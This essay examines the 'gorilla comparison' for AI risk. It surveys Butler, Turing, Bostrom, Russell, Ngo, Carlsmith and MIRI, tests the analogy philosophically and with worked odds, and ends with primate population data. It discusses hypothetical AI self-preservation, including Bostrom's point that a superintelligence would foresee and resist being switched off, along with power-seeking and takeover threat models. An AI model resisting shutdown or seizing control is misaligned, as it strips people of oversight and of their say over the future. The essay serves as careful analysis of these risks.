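# The gorilla comparison: does human dominance over other primates show what advanced AI could do to people?

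## The gorilla comparison and who has used it

The gorilla comparison is an argument by analogy about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people now decide how much forest gorillas have to live in and whether anyone may hunt them. Writers on AI risk attribute this control to human intelligence, and infer that machines more intelligent than people could leave people in roughly the same position as gorillas. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), who wrote in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would similarly depend on a machine superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later gave the comparison its name. In *Human Compatible*, Russell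 (2019) defined the "gorilla problem" as the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

The gorilla comparison uses what is known about humans and other primates to reason about the less familiar case of AI and humans. Some people who use it expect human extinction, others expect people to survive without any say in their future, and a few only want to make their readers careful. They differ partly because words like "power" and "dominance" cover several different things that happened to gorillas.

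### What happened to the gorillas, in five terms

When the gorilla comparison relies on "intelligence", the word needs to mean capability, which is how well an agent performs cognitive tasks such as planning, learning, communicating and inventing. Humans are far more capable than gorillas, but that does not by itself give a person power over a gorilla. An unarmed hiker would probably lose a fight with an angry silverback despite being much more capable.

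The hiker lacks power, the ability to change the world as one wants, even when others resist. Human power over gorillas comes from rifles, roads, chainsaws and governments, and from the number of people who can act together. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, an online essay that uses Russell's comparison, attributes human control over physically stronger species such as gorillas and tigers to technology, strength of numbers and cunning, of which only cunning is a trait of an individual mind.

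Russell's definitions bring capability and power close together. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. On those definitions, a machine that is highly intelligent in a world full of rivals is almost powerful already, so the gorilla comparison has little to add. If capability covers only cognitive tasks, whether it leads to power is an empirical question. Russell also warns against treating machine intelligence as one quantity. A search engine has excellent memory but can't plan, and a chess program is the reverse, so he expects no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence".

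One party is dominated by another when its fate depends mainly on the other's choices, whether or not those choices are cruel. A gorilla family in a park with armed guards is as dominated as one whose forest a mining company is about to clear, because in both places people decide what happens to the gorillas. Bostrom's sentence about the gorillas describes domination in this sense.

Displacement is the loss of territory, resources or numbers by one group as another expands, whether or not anyone intends it. A farmer who clears a hillside for crops may displace gorillas without ever having seen one. Transpolitica's essay remarks that humans do not particularly prioritise keeping eight billion gorillas alive. This is a fair description of displacement, which usually happens because people want the land for something else. Displacement and domination can each occur without the other. One animal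 population can crowd out another that it cannot control, and people can control the gorillas in a well-run park while their number grows.

Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, with or without extinction. Gorillas are a poor example of it. The philosopher Toby Ord, perhaps without meaning to, explains why in *The Precipice* (2020), where he points out that people could choose among a great variety of futures if enough of them wanted to, and that chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot. Chimpanzees never had control of their future in this sense, so they could not lose it to humans as people could lose it to AI. They did lose land, numbers and their independence from another species' decisions.

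### Butler's horses and Turing's pigs

The worry is older than the computer. Russell's history of it begins in 1847 with Richard Thornton, editor of a religious journal called the *Primitive Expounder*, who railed against mechanical calculators and wondered whether better ones might find a way to fix their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding. Thornton's remark stayed obscure, but in 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter under the name Cellarius that was remembered long afterward.

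In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler (1863) treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. In his account, human use selected among machines as natural selection does among living things. He concluded that people were building their own successors "in the supremacy of the earth."

Butler compared people to domestic animals. He wrote that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off than in his present wild state. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, which made the interests of the two inseparable. He added that this would hold until machines had reproductive organs of their own. Butler's machines dominate people but hardly displace them. His choice of animal matters a great deal here, because people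 look after horses for their usefulness, and a gorilla in the path of a road does not have that protection.

But the letter's closing paragraphs call for "war to the death" against every machine, and Butler adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it. He developed the idea at length in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the Erewhonians have banned all machinery after a civil war over it. Russell finds him "of two minds" in the novel. Butler mocks the Erewhonians' reasoning but also gives them a pleasant, productive country.

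Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, knew *Erewhon* and returned to the subject in two radio talks in 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), broadcast by the BBC on 15 May, he said that humans might one day be "superseded by the pig or the rat". Hardly anyone disputes this in theory, he said, but people don't worry about it because they have lived with pigs and rats for so long without the animals growing much more intelligent. He considered thinking machines a closer danger, which if it came at all would almost certainly come within a thousand years, a prospect he called "remote but not astronomically remote". Even if people could keep the machines under control, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, he thought humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

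A species can suffer the humiliation of losing rank and still keep control. Turing discussed control in the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which he gave on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. In the passage that Russell quotes, Turing expects thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concludes that people should expect them at some stage "to take control", as in Butler's novel. He does not say there what they would do with that control.

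### From gorillas to a second species

Bostrom used gorillas for the comparison instead of farm animals. *Superintelligence* argues that humans dominate other animals, despite their stronger muscles and sharper claws, because humans have cleverer brains. In the same way that the gorillas' fate now depends on humans, people's fate would depend on a superintelligent machine. This could be true even if the machine treated people well. Bostrom immediately added that people "get to make the first move", since they design AI systems, whereas the gorillas' ancestors did not design humans. He asked whether people can arrange the starting conditions so that they survive what comes after.

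A year later, in the TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) put more weight on how small the original difference had been. He showed the audience a picture of Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 word symbols, next to one of the physicist Edward Witten, and said their brains are basically the same. Witten's is a little larger and perhaps has a few tricks in its wiring, but only 250,000 generations separate humans from the common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take longer than that to evolve. Bostrom concluded that fairly minor changes had taken one lineage "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles". He granted that accumulated technology was the immediate cause of human success but treated the changes in the brain as the ultimate one. The distinction matters to the comparison because a chimpanzee faces the tools and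 knowledge of thousands of human generations rather than a single clever human.

In the same talk, Bostrom addressed the reply that people could shut a dangerous system down. He asked why the chimpanzees had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", or the Neanderthals, the extinct human relatives who once shared Europe and Asia with modern humans. Both had reasons to do so. Humans even have an off switch, he noted, and mimed choking himself. But humans foresee threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent system would do this better. The off-switch argument explains why the weaker side in a fight cannot undo the kind of dependence described in the book's gorilla passage. It applies only to a system that has some reason to resist, and the comparison with apes alone does not show that an AI would have one. Bostrom still told the audience he was "fairly optimistic" that people could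 build an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what they value.

In *The Merge*, a blog post that The Nation (2026) dates to 2017, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that two species are going to have conflict if both want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". He proposed that humans and AI merge, through electrodes in the brain or something as mild as close friendship with a chatbot, and called this "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, the small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed. The Nation reports that by 2026 Altman was instead writing about tools to "augment and elevate people". His 2017 argument fits the gorilla case poorly, because gorillas were living on land that people wanted and never competed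 with humans to be the dominant species.

Russell's treatment gave the comparison its name and is among the most guarded. He writes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. If gorillas could give an opinion on how that went, he says, it would be very negative, because their species now has no future beyond what humans "deign to allow". He calls the reaction a "queasy feeling" and doesn't base a forecast on it. If that feeling were all one had to go on, he says, the only plausible response would be to try to curtail AI research, which he thinks neither likely nor easy to enforce. So he uses the gorillas to introduce the problem, but bases his argument that more capable AI might be bad on the objectives people give to machines. His example is Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly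 that, and starved. A machine that pursues a badly stated objective, and is better than people at getting its way, would produce the same kind of harm. Russell's remedy is a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and therefore defers to them.

Ord writes out the steps that others had left implicit. He argues that unmatched intelligence gave humans unmatched power, which gave them control of their destiny. If researchers build something that surpasses people in almost every domain, then "without a very good plan to keep control" people should expect to lose their place as the most powerful species. Ord adds that this alone might not be much cause for concern, since there are many ways one might hope to keep control. He is concerned because the researchers working on those ways are making slow progress.

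Russell quotes the end of The Economist's review of *Superintelligence*, which judged that bringing "a second intelligent species onto Earth" deserved hard thinking. The AI researcher Richard Ngo later gave the name "second species" to an argument. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) starts from the fact that people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. It argues that AI systems will eventually do such tasks better, and that if they do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. Ngo put "species" in quotation marks and acknowledged that this short version relies on "several vague concepts and intuitions". He then defended a longer version in four claims, about intelligence, agency, goals and control.

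### Extinction, lost control or a warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, takes the gloomiest position. In *The Problem* (2024, last revised in December 2025), MIRI writes that the expected outcome of building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods "is human extinction". It argues that AI systems have no capability ceiling at the human level, that they are very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI wants governments to act aggressively enough to prevent extinction.

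The gorilla comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because gorillas still exist. Humans have driven other species extinct, so there is precedent for the outcome MIRI expects. But an argument from apes to extinction needs a further reason to think that AI would leave people less room than people have left the apes. MIRI tries to give one with its claim about wrong goals.

Ord writes that an AI takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" but could still be an existential catastrophe, because people would have permanently given up control over the future. With luck the result might be decent, but it could just as easily be a dystopia that nobody could later repair. He also allows that people could lose control gradually, by handing over more and more decisions, without AI ever seizing power. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) used a still milder word, "marginalization",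 for what happened to the gorillas.

The versions also differ in what the bad outcome depends on. Ngo's depends on AI systems not wanting to obey. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 page by Katja Grace and colleagues that collects several of these texts, leaves out that condition. It summarises the argument as saying that if another "species" with superior cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control and the future will lose most of its value. This version is easier to remember but much harder to defend, since it implies that even a superintelligence devoted to human interests would ruin the future. The page also lists objections, including that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them.

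The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes from 2024, is among the more cautious people to use the comparison. His version has one premise, that advanced AI would be like a second and more powerful species, and the conclusion is "That's scary". He describes it as "very far from airtight logic" and uses it when he has two sentences to explain the risk. "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans" can be good advice even if the chances of disaster are modest, but it is not an estimate of those chances.

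Turing thought this was perhaps centuries away, and Ord wrote in 2020 that no existing system could do any of the things a takeover would require. As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. MIRI does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

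## The comparison written out as an argument

Carlsmith's two-sentence version of the comparison leaves out the steps between apes and AI. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, wrote those steps down for AI Impacts. In substance they run as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans have better cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. Therefore a new "species" with better abilities than humans would come to dominate humans in the same way.
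3. AI will in effect be a species of that kind.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

Few people would dispute that humans dominate gorillas. The word "because" adds a causal claim that people do dispute, since the cause might be shared culture more than anything in individual brains. The rule about a new species generalizes this causal claim from one past case into a law. The statement about AI is a prediction about technology. It also classes software as a species, but the argument needs only a group of agents with superior abilities, and Grace and Young keep "species" in quotation marks. The conclusion is another prediction, and it follows from the general law and the prediction about AI, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of those two.

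### From better abilities to dominance

The general law does not follow from the claim about humans and other animals. A dropped match can be the main cause of a house fire, but most dropped matches burn nothing down, because a fire also needs dry timber and nobody nearby to put it out. Similarly, superior ability could be the main reason humans dominate gorillas and still not lead to domination where some other condition is missing. Humans wanted the land gorillas lived on, for instance, and gorillas could neither bargain over it nor organise to defend it.

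The phrase "in the same way" makes the claim stronger still. People cleared forests for crops, hunted apes for meat, and later set up reserves and zoos. Each reflects something people need or enjoy. An AI system might have no use for farmland or zoos, so even if it would dominate people, the comparison doesn't show what that domination would be like.

The argument also uses the word "abilities" loosely. Grace and Young begin with cognitive and coordination abilities but then write only of superior abilities, which would include a chess program's skill at chess. Someone can agree that AI will beat people at a great many tasks without agreeing that it will be better at getting millions of agents to work together, which Grace and Young say is part of what made humans dominant.

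The argument would be valid if it included a law that a group with far better cognitive and coordination abilities than another always comes to dominate it. But that law looks false, since elephants have not obviously dominated moths. Changing "always" to "often" avoids this counterexample, but then the argument supports only some probability that AI would dominate people, and how high that probability is depends on which of the other conditions hold for AI.

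Grace and Young also raise the objection that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. This doesn't affect the four steps, because their conclusion is domination, not extinction, and a colony is a clear case of domination. The objection matters more for an argument from domination to disempowerment, because disempowerment has to last.

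### How philosophers test an analogy

The gorilla comparison argues by analogy from a source case, humans and other primates, to a target case, AI and humans. The feature it carries over is domination. The philosopher Paul Bartha reviews how to judge such arguments in *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He writes that no one has ever found an acceptable set of rules for valid inference by analogy, though philosophers have had more success explaining why particular analogies are good or bad.

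Listing more similarities does little to strengthen an analogy unless they bear on the conclusion. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several of them have moons. More similarities of this kind would not have helped his case much, since he had no reason to think that moons or rotation produce life.

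Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, addressed this problem in 1966 by setting out an analogy as a table with one column for each case. Each row shows a likeness or a difference between the cases. Each column shows the connections within one case, such as whether Earth's rotation has anything to do with life on Earth. Hesse required that the connections in the source column be causal and that the target not be known to lack anything essential to them. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. The amount of fluid stays constant as it flows, but they later discovered that the amount of heat does not, which for Hesse made the analogy unacceptable.

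Bartha thinks Hesse was roughly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. It was a good argument, although Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the one he predicted. Bartha's own test, published in 2010, has two parts. The source case must have a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the feature being inferred. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, which means that the two cases have no critical difference.

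A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and one of them argued by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is cold like Antarctica, but cold makes life harder. The warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago is therefore the better candidate, even though it resembles Antarctica less. Similarly, AI's similarities to humans are of little use until we know which of them helped make humans dominant. The table applies Bartha's test to the gorilla comparison.

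| Feature | Did it help humans to dominate gorillas? | Would it hold between AI and humans? |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger side is far better at planning, learning and inventing | Probably, though people dispute how much | Yes, by assumption |
| The stronger side acts together in large numbers | Yes | Possibly: AI systems are easy to copy, but the copies might not work together against people |
| Only the stronger side has advanced technology | Yes | Not at first: people start out with all of it |
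| The stronger side has a drive to survive and expand | Yes | Unknown: ability alone does not settle it |
| Both sides need the same land or resources | Yes, especially for displacement | Partly: computers need energy and space |
| The weaker side shaped the stronger one | No: apes did not steer human evolution | Yes: people design and train AI systems |

The comparison does fairly well on the source-case part of the test, because few people deny that human minds contributed to human dominance. It does worse on the target-case part, because people design AI and already have technology, and either fact could be a critical difference. Most of the entries in the right-hand column depend on facts about AI that can't be learned by studying apes.

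Even a successful analogy may not make its conclusion likely. Bartha notes that people who call a claim plausible may mean that it has a certain probability, or only that it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing the drug meperidine on mice and saw their tails curve into an S shape, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also kill pain as morphine does. The similarity gave him a reason to test the drug for pain relief, but it took trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans to show that he was right.

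### The premises Ngo adds

The longer version of the second species argument in *AGI safety from first principles* fills in several of the uncertain entries. Ngo's four premises are these:

- **Intelligence.** People will build AI systems that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
- **Agency and large-scale goals.** These systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. Many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and the goals that a system learns will sometimes generalise to a larger scope.
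- **Misalignment.** By default the goals will differ from what people want, because human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
- **Control.** Such systems would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

The word "general" in the premise about intelligence rules out the chess program. The premise about goals fills a larger gap, since a system able to take over might not try to. Ngo writes that humans needed a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence to succeed. A species with human intelligence but without that drive might not have cleared the gorillas' forests.

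The argument needs a premise about misalignment to explain why the result would be bad for people. An AI system that runs a power grid exactly as its owners wish controls a great deal, but the owners still decide what happens. Grace and Young include such a premise only in a separate argument on the same page, about "competent non-aligned agents". That argument reaches much the same conclusion as Ngo's without mentioning animals.

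Of the four premises, only the one about control links ability to power. Ngo says that whether misaligned systems would gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, what limits people place on the systems when they are used, and how well people cooperate politically and economically. The gorilla case has no counterpart to these conditions. Gorillas never had the chance to inspect early humans or restrict what they did.

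Ngo is most confident about intelligence, then control, then misalignment, and least confident about agency and large-scale goals, in each case assuming that the earlier premises hold. He concedes that his arguments about goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism, the habit of treating nonhuman things as if they were people. The comparison with apes gives the most support to the premises Ngo was already fairly confident about. Human history is good evidence that intelligence and coordination can lead to control, given a motive, but poor evidence about whether an AI system would have that motive.

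Each added premise closes a gap in the argument but could itself be false. For example, if each of four premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

### An intuition pump or a picture of helplessness

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, called the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He observed that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, that human control over other species still has limits, and that intelligence may not best explain the control people do have. He gave more weight to the fact that people can steer much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

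Carlsmith kept the worry but rested his case on six premises that do not mention apes. He argued that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would bring them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power today, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
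3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous harm, on the order of a trillion dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

He put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% in May 2022. The four-step version uses "abilities" loosely, but his first premise is more precise because he counts only abilities that bring power in the present world. This links capability more closely to power, but it also means that AI has to achieve more before the argument applies.

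In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) wrote that he likes the comparison as an "intuition pump", a philosophical term for a story that prompts an intuition without proving it. In a footnote, he gives a sentence he might add if there is time: if superintelligent AI systems end up with goals that conflict with human interests, people won't be able to stop them. That sentence contains a conditional version of Ngo's premise about misalignment and most of his premise about control. Opening with chimpanzees leads listeners to imagine a conflict between species, and Carlsmith regrets how much such a story leaves out, including the curiosity and care with which people might meet a new kind of mind.

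Ngo defends a similar use of the argument by separating how likely it is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. He borrows an example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. People might doubt the message or the aliens' hostility, but they should still put a lot of effort into preparing. Ngo also warns that if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%, the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion to clear up before anyone could start work on safety.

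In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, published in September, the essayist Mike Brock (2026) complains about podcast guests who ask listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has said what intelligence means. The gorilla, he writes, gives the listener "a picture of helplessness" but does not establish which capacities would put people in that position. An argument would have to identify what the machine can do and explain how that gives it power over people who may oppose it. The version he criticizes goes from being better at a task to being generally smarter, and then to being able to pursue a future of one's own choosing, without arguing for either step.

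Brock cites two careful definitions of intelligence to show how much depends on the definition. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Bostrom uses the word to mean, roughly, skill at finding means to an end. A system could do well by one measure and badly by the other, so someone who says AI will be "smarter" needs to say in which sense.

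I think Brock is right that the short version leaves a gap between superior ability and dominance. His criticism is weaker against Ngo and Carlsmith, who set out the intermediate steps so that critics can attack them one at a time. Brock is also right that a system can choose actions that lead to an outcome without feeling any concern for it, but this gives people little protection, because software without feelings could displace them as unthinkingly as the farmer on the hillside displaces gorillas.

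### How much one case can prove

Aristotle described a form of argument that moves from one example to a general rule and then to a new case. In his example, the Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians was bad for Thebes, so wars against neighbours are bad, so Athens should not fight its neighbour Thebes. Grace and Young's four steps follow the same pattern, and they depend on how far a single example can support a rule.

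A small calculation gives an idea of this. Its numbers are illustrative. On a strong hypothesis, a species with a large advantage in capability comes to dominate the others 90% of the time. On a weak hypothesis, it does so 30% of the time. Someone who begins undecided gives the two hypotheses even odds and then observes one such species, which turns out to be dominant. That observation is three times as likely on the strong hypothesis as on the weak one, so the odds change as follows:

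1/1 × 0.9/0.3 = 3/1

Odds of 3 to 1 mean that the strong hypothesis is now 75% likely. The forecast for the next case changes less. This one observation raises it by 15 percentage points, from 60% (the average of 90% and 30%) to 75% (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%). The increase applies to AI only if AI and humans are the same kind of case as humans and apes. Adding chimpanzees and tigers to the gorillas would not raise the forecast much further, because the same species dominates all of them.

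The update shrinks when we consider that the people asking why humans are dominant belong to the dominant species. If only a dominant species ever asks this question, then everyone who asks it will find their own species dominant, whichever hypothesis is true. The observation is then certain on both hypotheses, so the odds stay even.

A clever species that dominated nobody might still ask the question. If it were half as likely to ask as a dominant species, the species that ask would be dominant about 95% of the time on the strong hypothesis and 46% on the weak one. The odds would move to about 2 to 1 in favor of the strong hypothesis. If it were a tenth as likely, the figures would be 99% and 81%, and the odds would barely move, to about 1.2 to 1.

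These figures assume that someone exists to ask the question. Some philosophers also treat that person's existence as evidence, and because it is more likely under the strong hypothesis, their method brings the odds back to 3 to 1. The dispute is over what to infer from the fact alone that humans came out on top. The problem is much smaller for evidence about how humans did so, or about pairs of animals that don't include humans.

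### How often the intelligence gap carries the case

Brock's complaint was about podcasts, and a study of a different podcast offers a rough check on it. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast had said about the risks of AI. Two language models independently broke each guest's reasoning into premises and conclusions, and a third compared and combined the results. Two doctoral students checked the 200 chains of reasoning extracted from 30 interview summaries and accepted 196 without reservation.

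In the September 2026 revision of their study, Truong and colleagues list 106 conclusions on the pessimistic side of the debate about existential risk. They group the reasoning behind these conclusions by causal mechanism, with 115 chains of reasoning in all. The mechanism closest to the gorilla comparison is "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable", in which AI surpasses human intelligence, a much more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and people therefore cannot control it. Only 6 chains, from 4 speakers, use this mechanism. In another 7 chains, from 6 speakers, AI makes humans obsolete and becomes their successor species.

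The largest group has 14 chains from 12 speakers. These speakers also expect AI to be far more capable than people, but add that its goals will be misaligned and that it will seek resources and its own preservation in pursuing them. Other speakers point to AI that improves itself beyond human oversight (10 chains) or to safety work that falls behind rapid progress (9 chains). Many pessimistic arguments on the programme thus include a gap in intelligence, but only a few rely on it alone.

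The method may make the speakers look more careful than they were. The language models added unstated premises wherever a chain needed them to be coherent, so a guest who jumped from "smarter" to "dominant" could be credited with some of the missing steps. In the original version, Truong and colleagues reported that forecasts about existential risk almost always rested on causal claims and definitions that the speaker had not stated, which is close to what Brock says. Fridman's guests also usually talk for two or three hours, and guests on shorter programmes have less time to state their premises.

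Truong and colleagues then compared optimists with pessimists and found 7,526 pairs of chains about existential risk whose conclusions could not both be true. They measured how often each kind of premise was the point of conflict, relative to how common it was in the chains. Forecasts were the point of conflict about 15 percentage points more often than expected, and causal claims about 8 points more often, while claims about present or past facts were about 20 points less often. Value judgements were close to the expected level. People disagree about the gorilla argument in a similar way, since both sides can agree that humans dominate gorillas and still disagree about why, and about what AI will do.

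One of the pairs contrasts the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible. Truong and colleagues traced the disagreement over these analogies to different expectations about the future: LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards, while Yampolskiy expects it to keep modifying itself until no safeguard can be guaranteed.

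## What human expansion did to other primates

Most primates are declining because of people, though by very different amounts. Even among eastern gorillas, the population of one subspecies has fallen by more than half in about 20 years, while that of the other, which lives in nearby mountains, has grown. The capability gap between gorillas and people is the same in both places, so something else must explain the difference.

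### How many apes are left

Wild apes are hard to see, so most surveys count the sleeping nests that great apes build nearly every night. Surveyors walk through the forest, count the nests they pass, and calculate the number of apes using estimates of how often an ape builds a nest and how long a nest takes to rot. Infants sleep with their mothers, so they aren't included in the totals.

The largest survey of this kind covers western lowland gorillas, which make up close to 99% of all gorillas, and the central chimpanzees that share their forests. In *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*, Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018) combined nest counts from 59 sites in five countries, collected over 61,000 person-days of fieldwork between 2003 and 2013. They then used a statistical model to estimate numbers in the forest that had not been surveyed.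 They estimated that there were about 362,000 gorillas in 2013, with a 95% confidence interval of about 303,000 to 460,000.

Mountain gorillas are few enough that teams can count them by sweeping the forest, collecting dung at nests and using DNA to tell individuals apart. UC Davis, in *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise*, gives the last full total as 1,063, with 604 in the Virunga volcanoes and at least 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest. Fieldwork for a newer census is finished, and a Ugandan wildlife official told Xinhua (2026), in *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts*, that preliminary data show another increase, but the final count was still to come.

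Three other sources supply figures for the table below. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) describes an assessment that more than 60 experts contributed to. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* (2026) collects earlier estimates for western chimpanzees. *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans* (2026) compares a survey from 2021–2023 with one from 2011.

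| Population | Latest estimate | Measured change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | 361,919 (2013) | Down 19.4% from 2005 to 2013 | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Grauer's gorilla | Fewer than 7,000 | Down about 60% in about 20 years | Senckenberg |
| Mountain gorilla | 1,063 (2015–2018) | Up from fewer than 620 in the 1980s | UC Davis; Senckenberg |
| Western chimpanzee | 52,800 | Down 80% from 1990 to 2014 | *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* |
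| Central chimpanzee | 128,760 (2005–2013) | No significant change | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,694 (2021–2023) | Down 19.5% since 2011 | *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans* |

Chimpanzees are the most numerous apes after humans, or close to it. *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* cites estimates of 181,000 to 256,000 for the eastern subspecies and 6,000 to 9,000 for the Nigeria-Cameroon subspecies. Including the two subspecies in the table, the total is roughly 370,000 to 450,000. Bonobos live only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and surveys have covered just part of their range. The usual estimate is a minimum of 15,000 to 20,000.

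Some primate populations are so small that a single disaster can kill a significant share of them. The Cross River gorilla of Nigeria and Cameroon has fewer than 250 adults left, according to Re:wild's *The world's 25 most endangered primates 2023–2025*. The 2021–2023 survey found 716 Tapanuli orangutans, a species first described in 2017. Terra Daily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape* (2026) reports that a cyclone in November 2025 set off landslides in their forest that killed an estimated 58 of them, about 7% of the species. Researchers inferred the deaths from the forest loss visible in satellite images and did not count bodies.

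### The other five hundred species

Apes are a small share of primates, which also include monkeys, lemurs, lorises and tarsiers. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) counts a species as threatened if its Red List classes it as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. In 2017, Estrada and colleagues found that about 60% of primate species were threatened and about 75% were declining. Fernández, Kerhoas and colleagues (2021), in *The Current Status of the World's Primates*, reviewed the Red List in July 2020 and found that 319 of 491 species (65%) were threatened. The newest total, from Re:wild, is 466 of 721 species and subspecies (also about 65%).

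Part of the rise in these figures may come from newer data, since the 2017 study relied largely on Red List data from 2008, as Fernández and colleagues point out. The list of primates also keeps changing, with 104 newly described in the past 25 years. Populations are now declining in 93% of primate species, according to a 2022 study by Estrada and Garber cited in *Djaffa Mountains guereza (Colobus guereza gallarum) abundance in forests*.

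The damage varies widely by region. In the 2020 data, 96% of primate species in Madagascar were threatened, compared with 84% in Asia, 51% in Africa and 40% in the Americas. Every great ape species except humans is threatened.

Extinction is rarer than these percentages might suggest. The primatologist Russell Mittermeier told the congress described in Mongabay's *New list of primates in peril aims to focus attention* (2025) that no primate species had been formally declared extinct in the 20th century or so far in the 21st. The true record may be worse, since nobody has recorded a sighting of Miss Waldron's red colobus, a West African monkey, in decades. Losses from whole countries are well established. Western chimpanzees have disappeared from three of the eleven countries where they used to live, and two gibbon species have disappeared from China.

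### Land, meat, disease and trade

Fernández and colleagues also tallied the threats that the Red List records for each species. Farming affects 392 of the 491 species, hunting 327 and logging 322. Only 21 are listed in the category for disease and invasive species. These tallies can mislead because most Red List entries don't record how severe the threat is. Disease, for example, is listed for very few species but has killed apes in large numbers.

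People clear forests mostly to grow crops. Between 2001 and 2015, small farms accounted for 92% of forest loss in sub-Saharan Africa, while commodities such as palm oil and rubber accounted for 78% in Asia. Small operators clear forest in Asia too. Around Batang Toru, where most Tapanuli orangutans live, small-scale farming and logging cause about 70% of direct forest loss, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026), although a hydropower plant and a gold mine get more attention.

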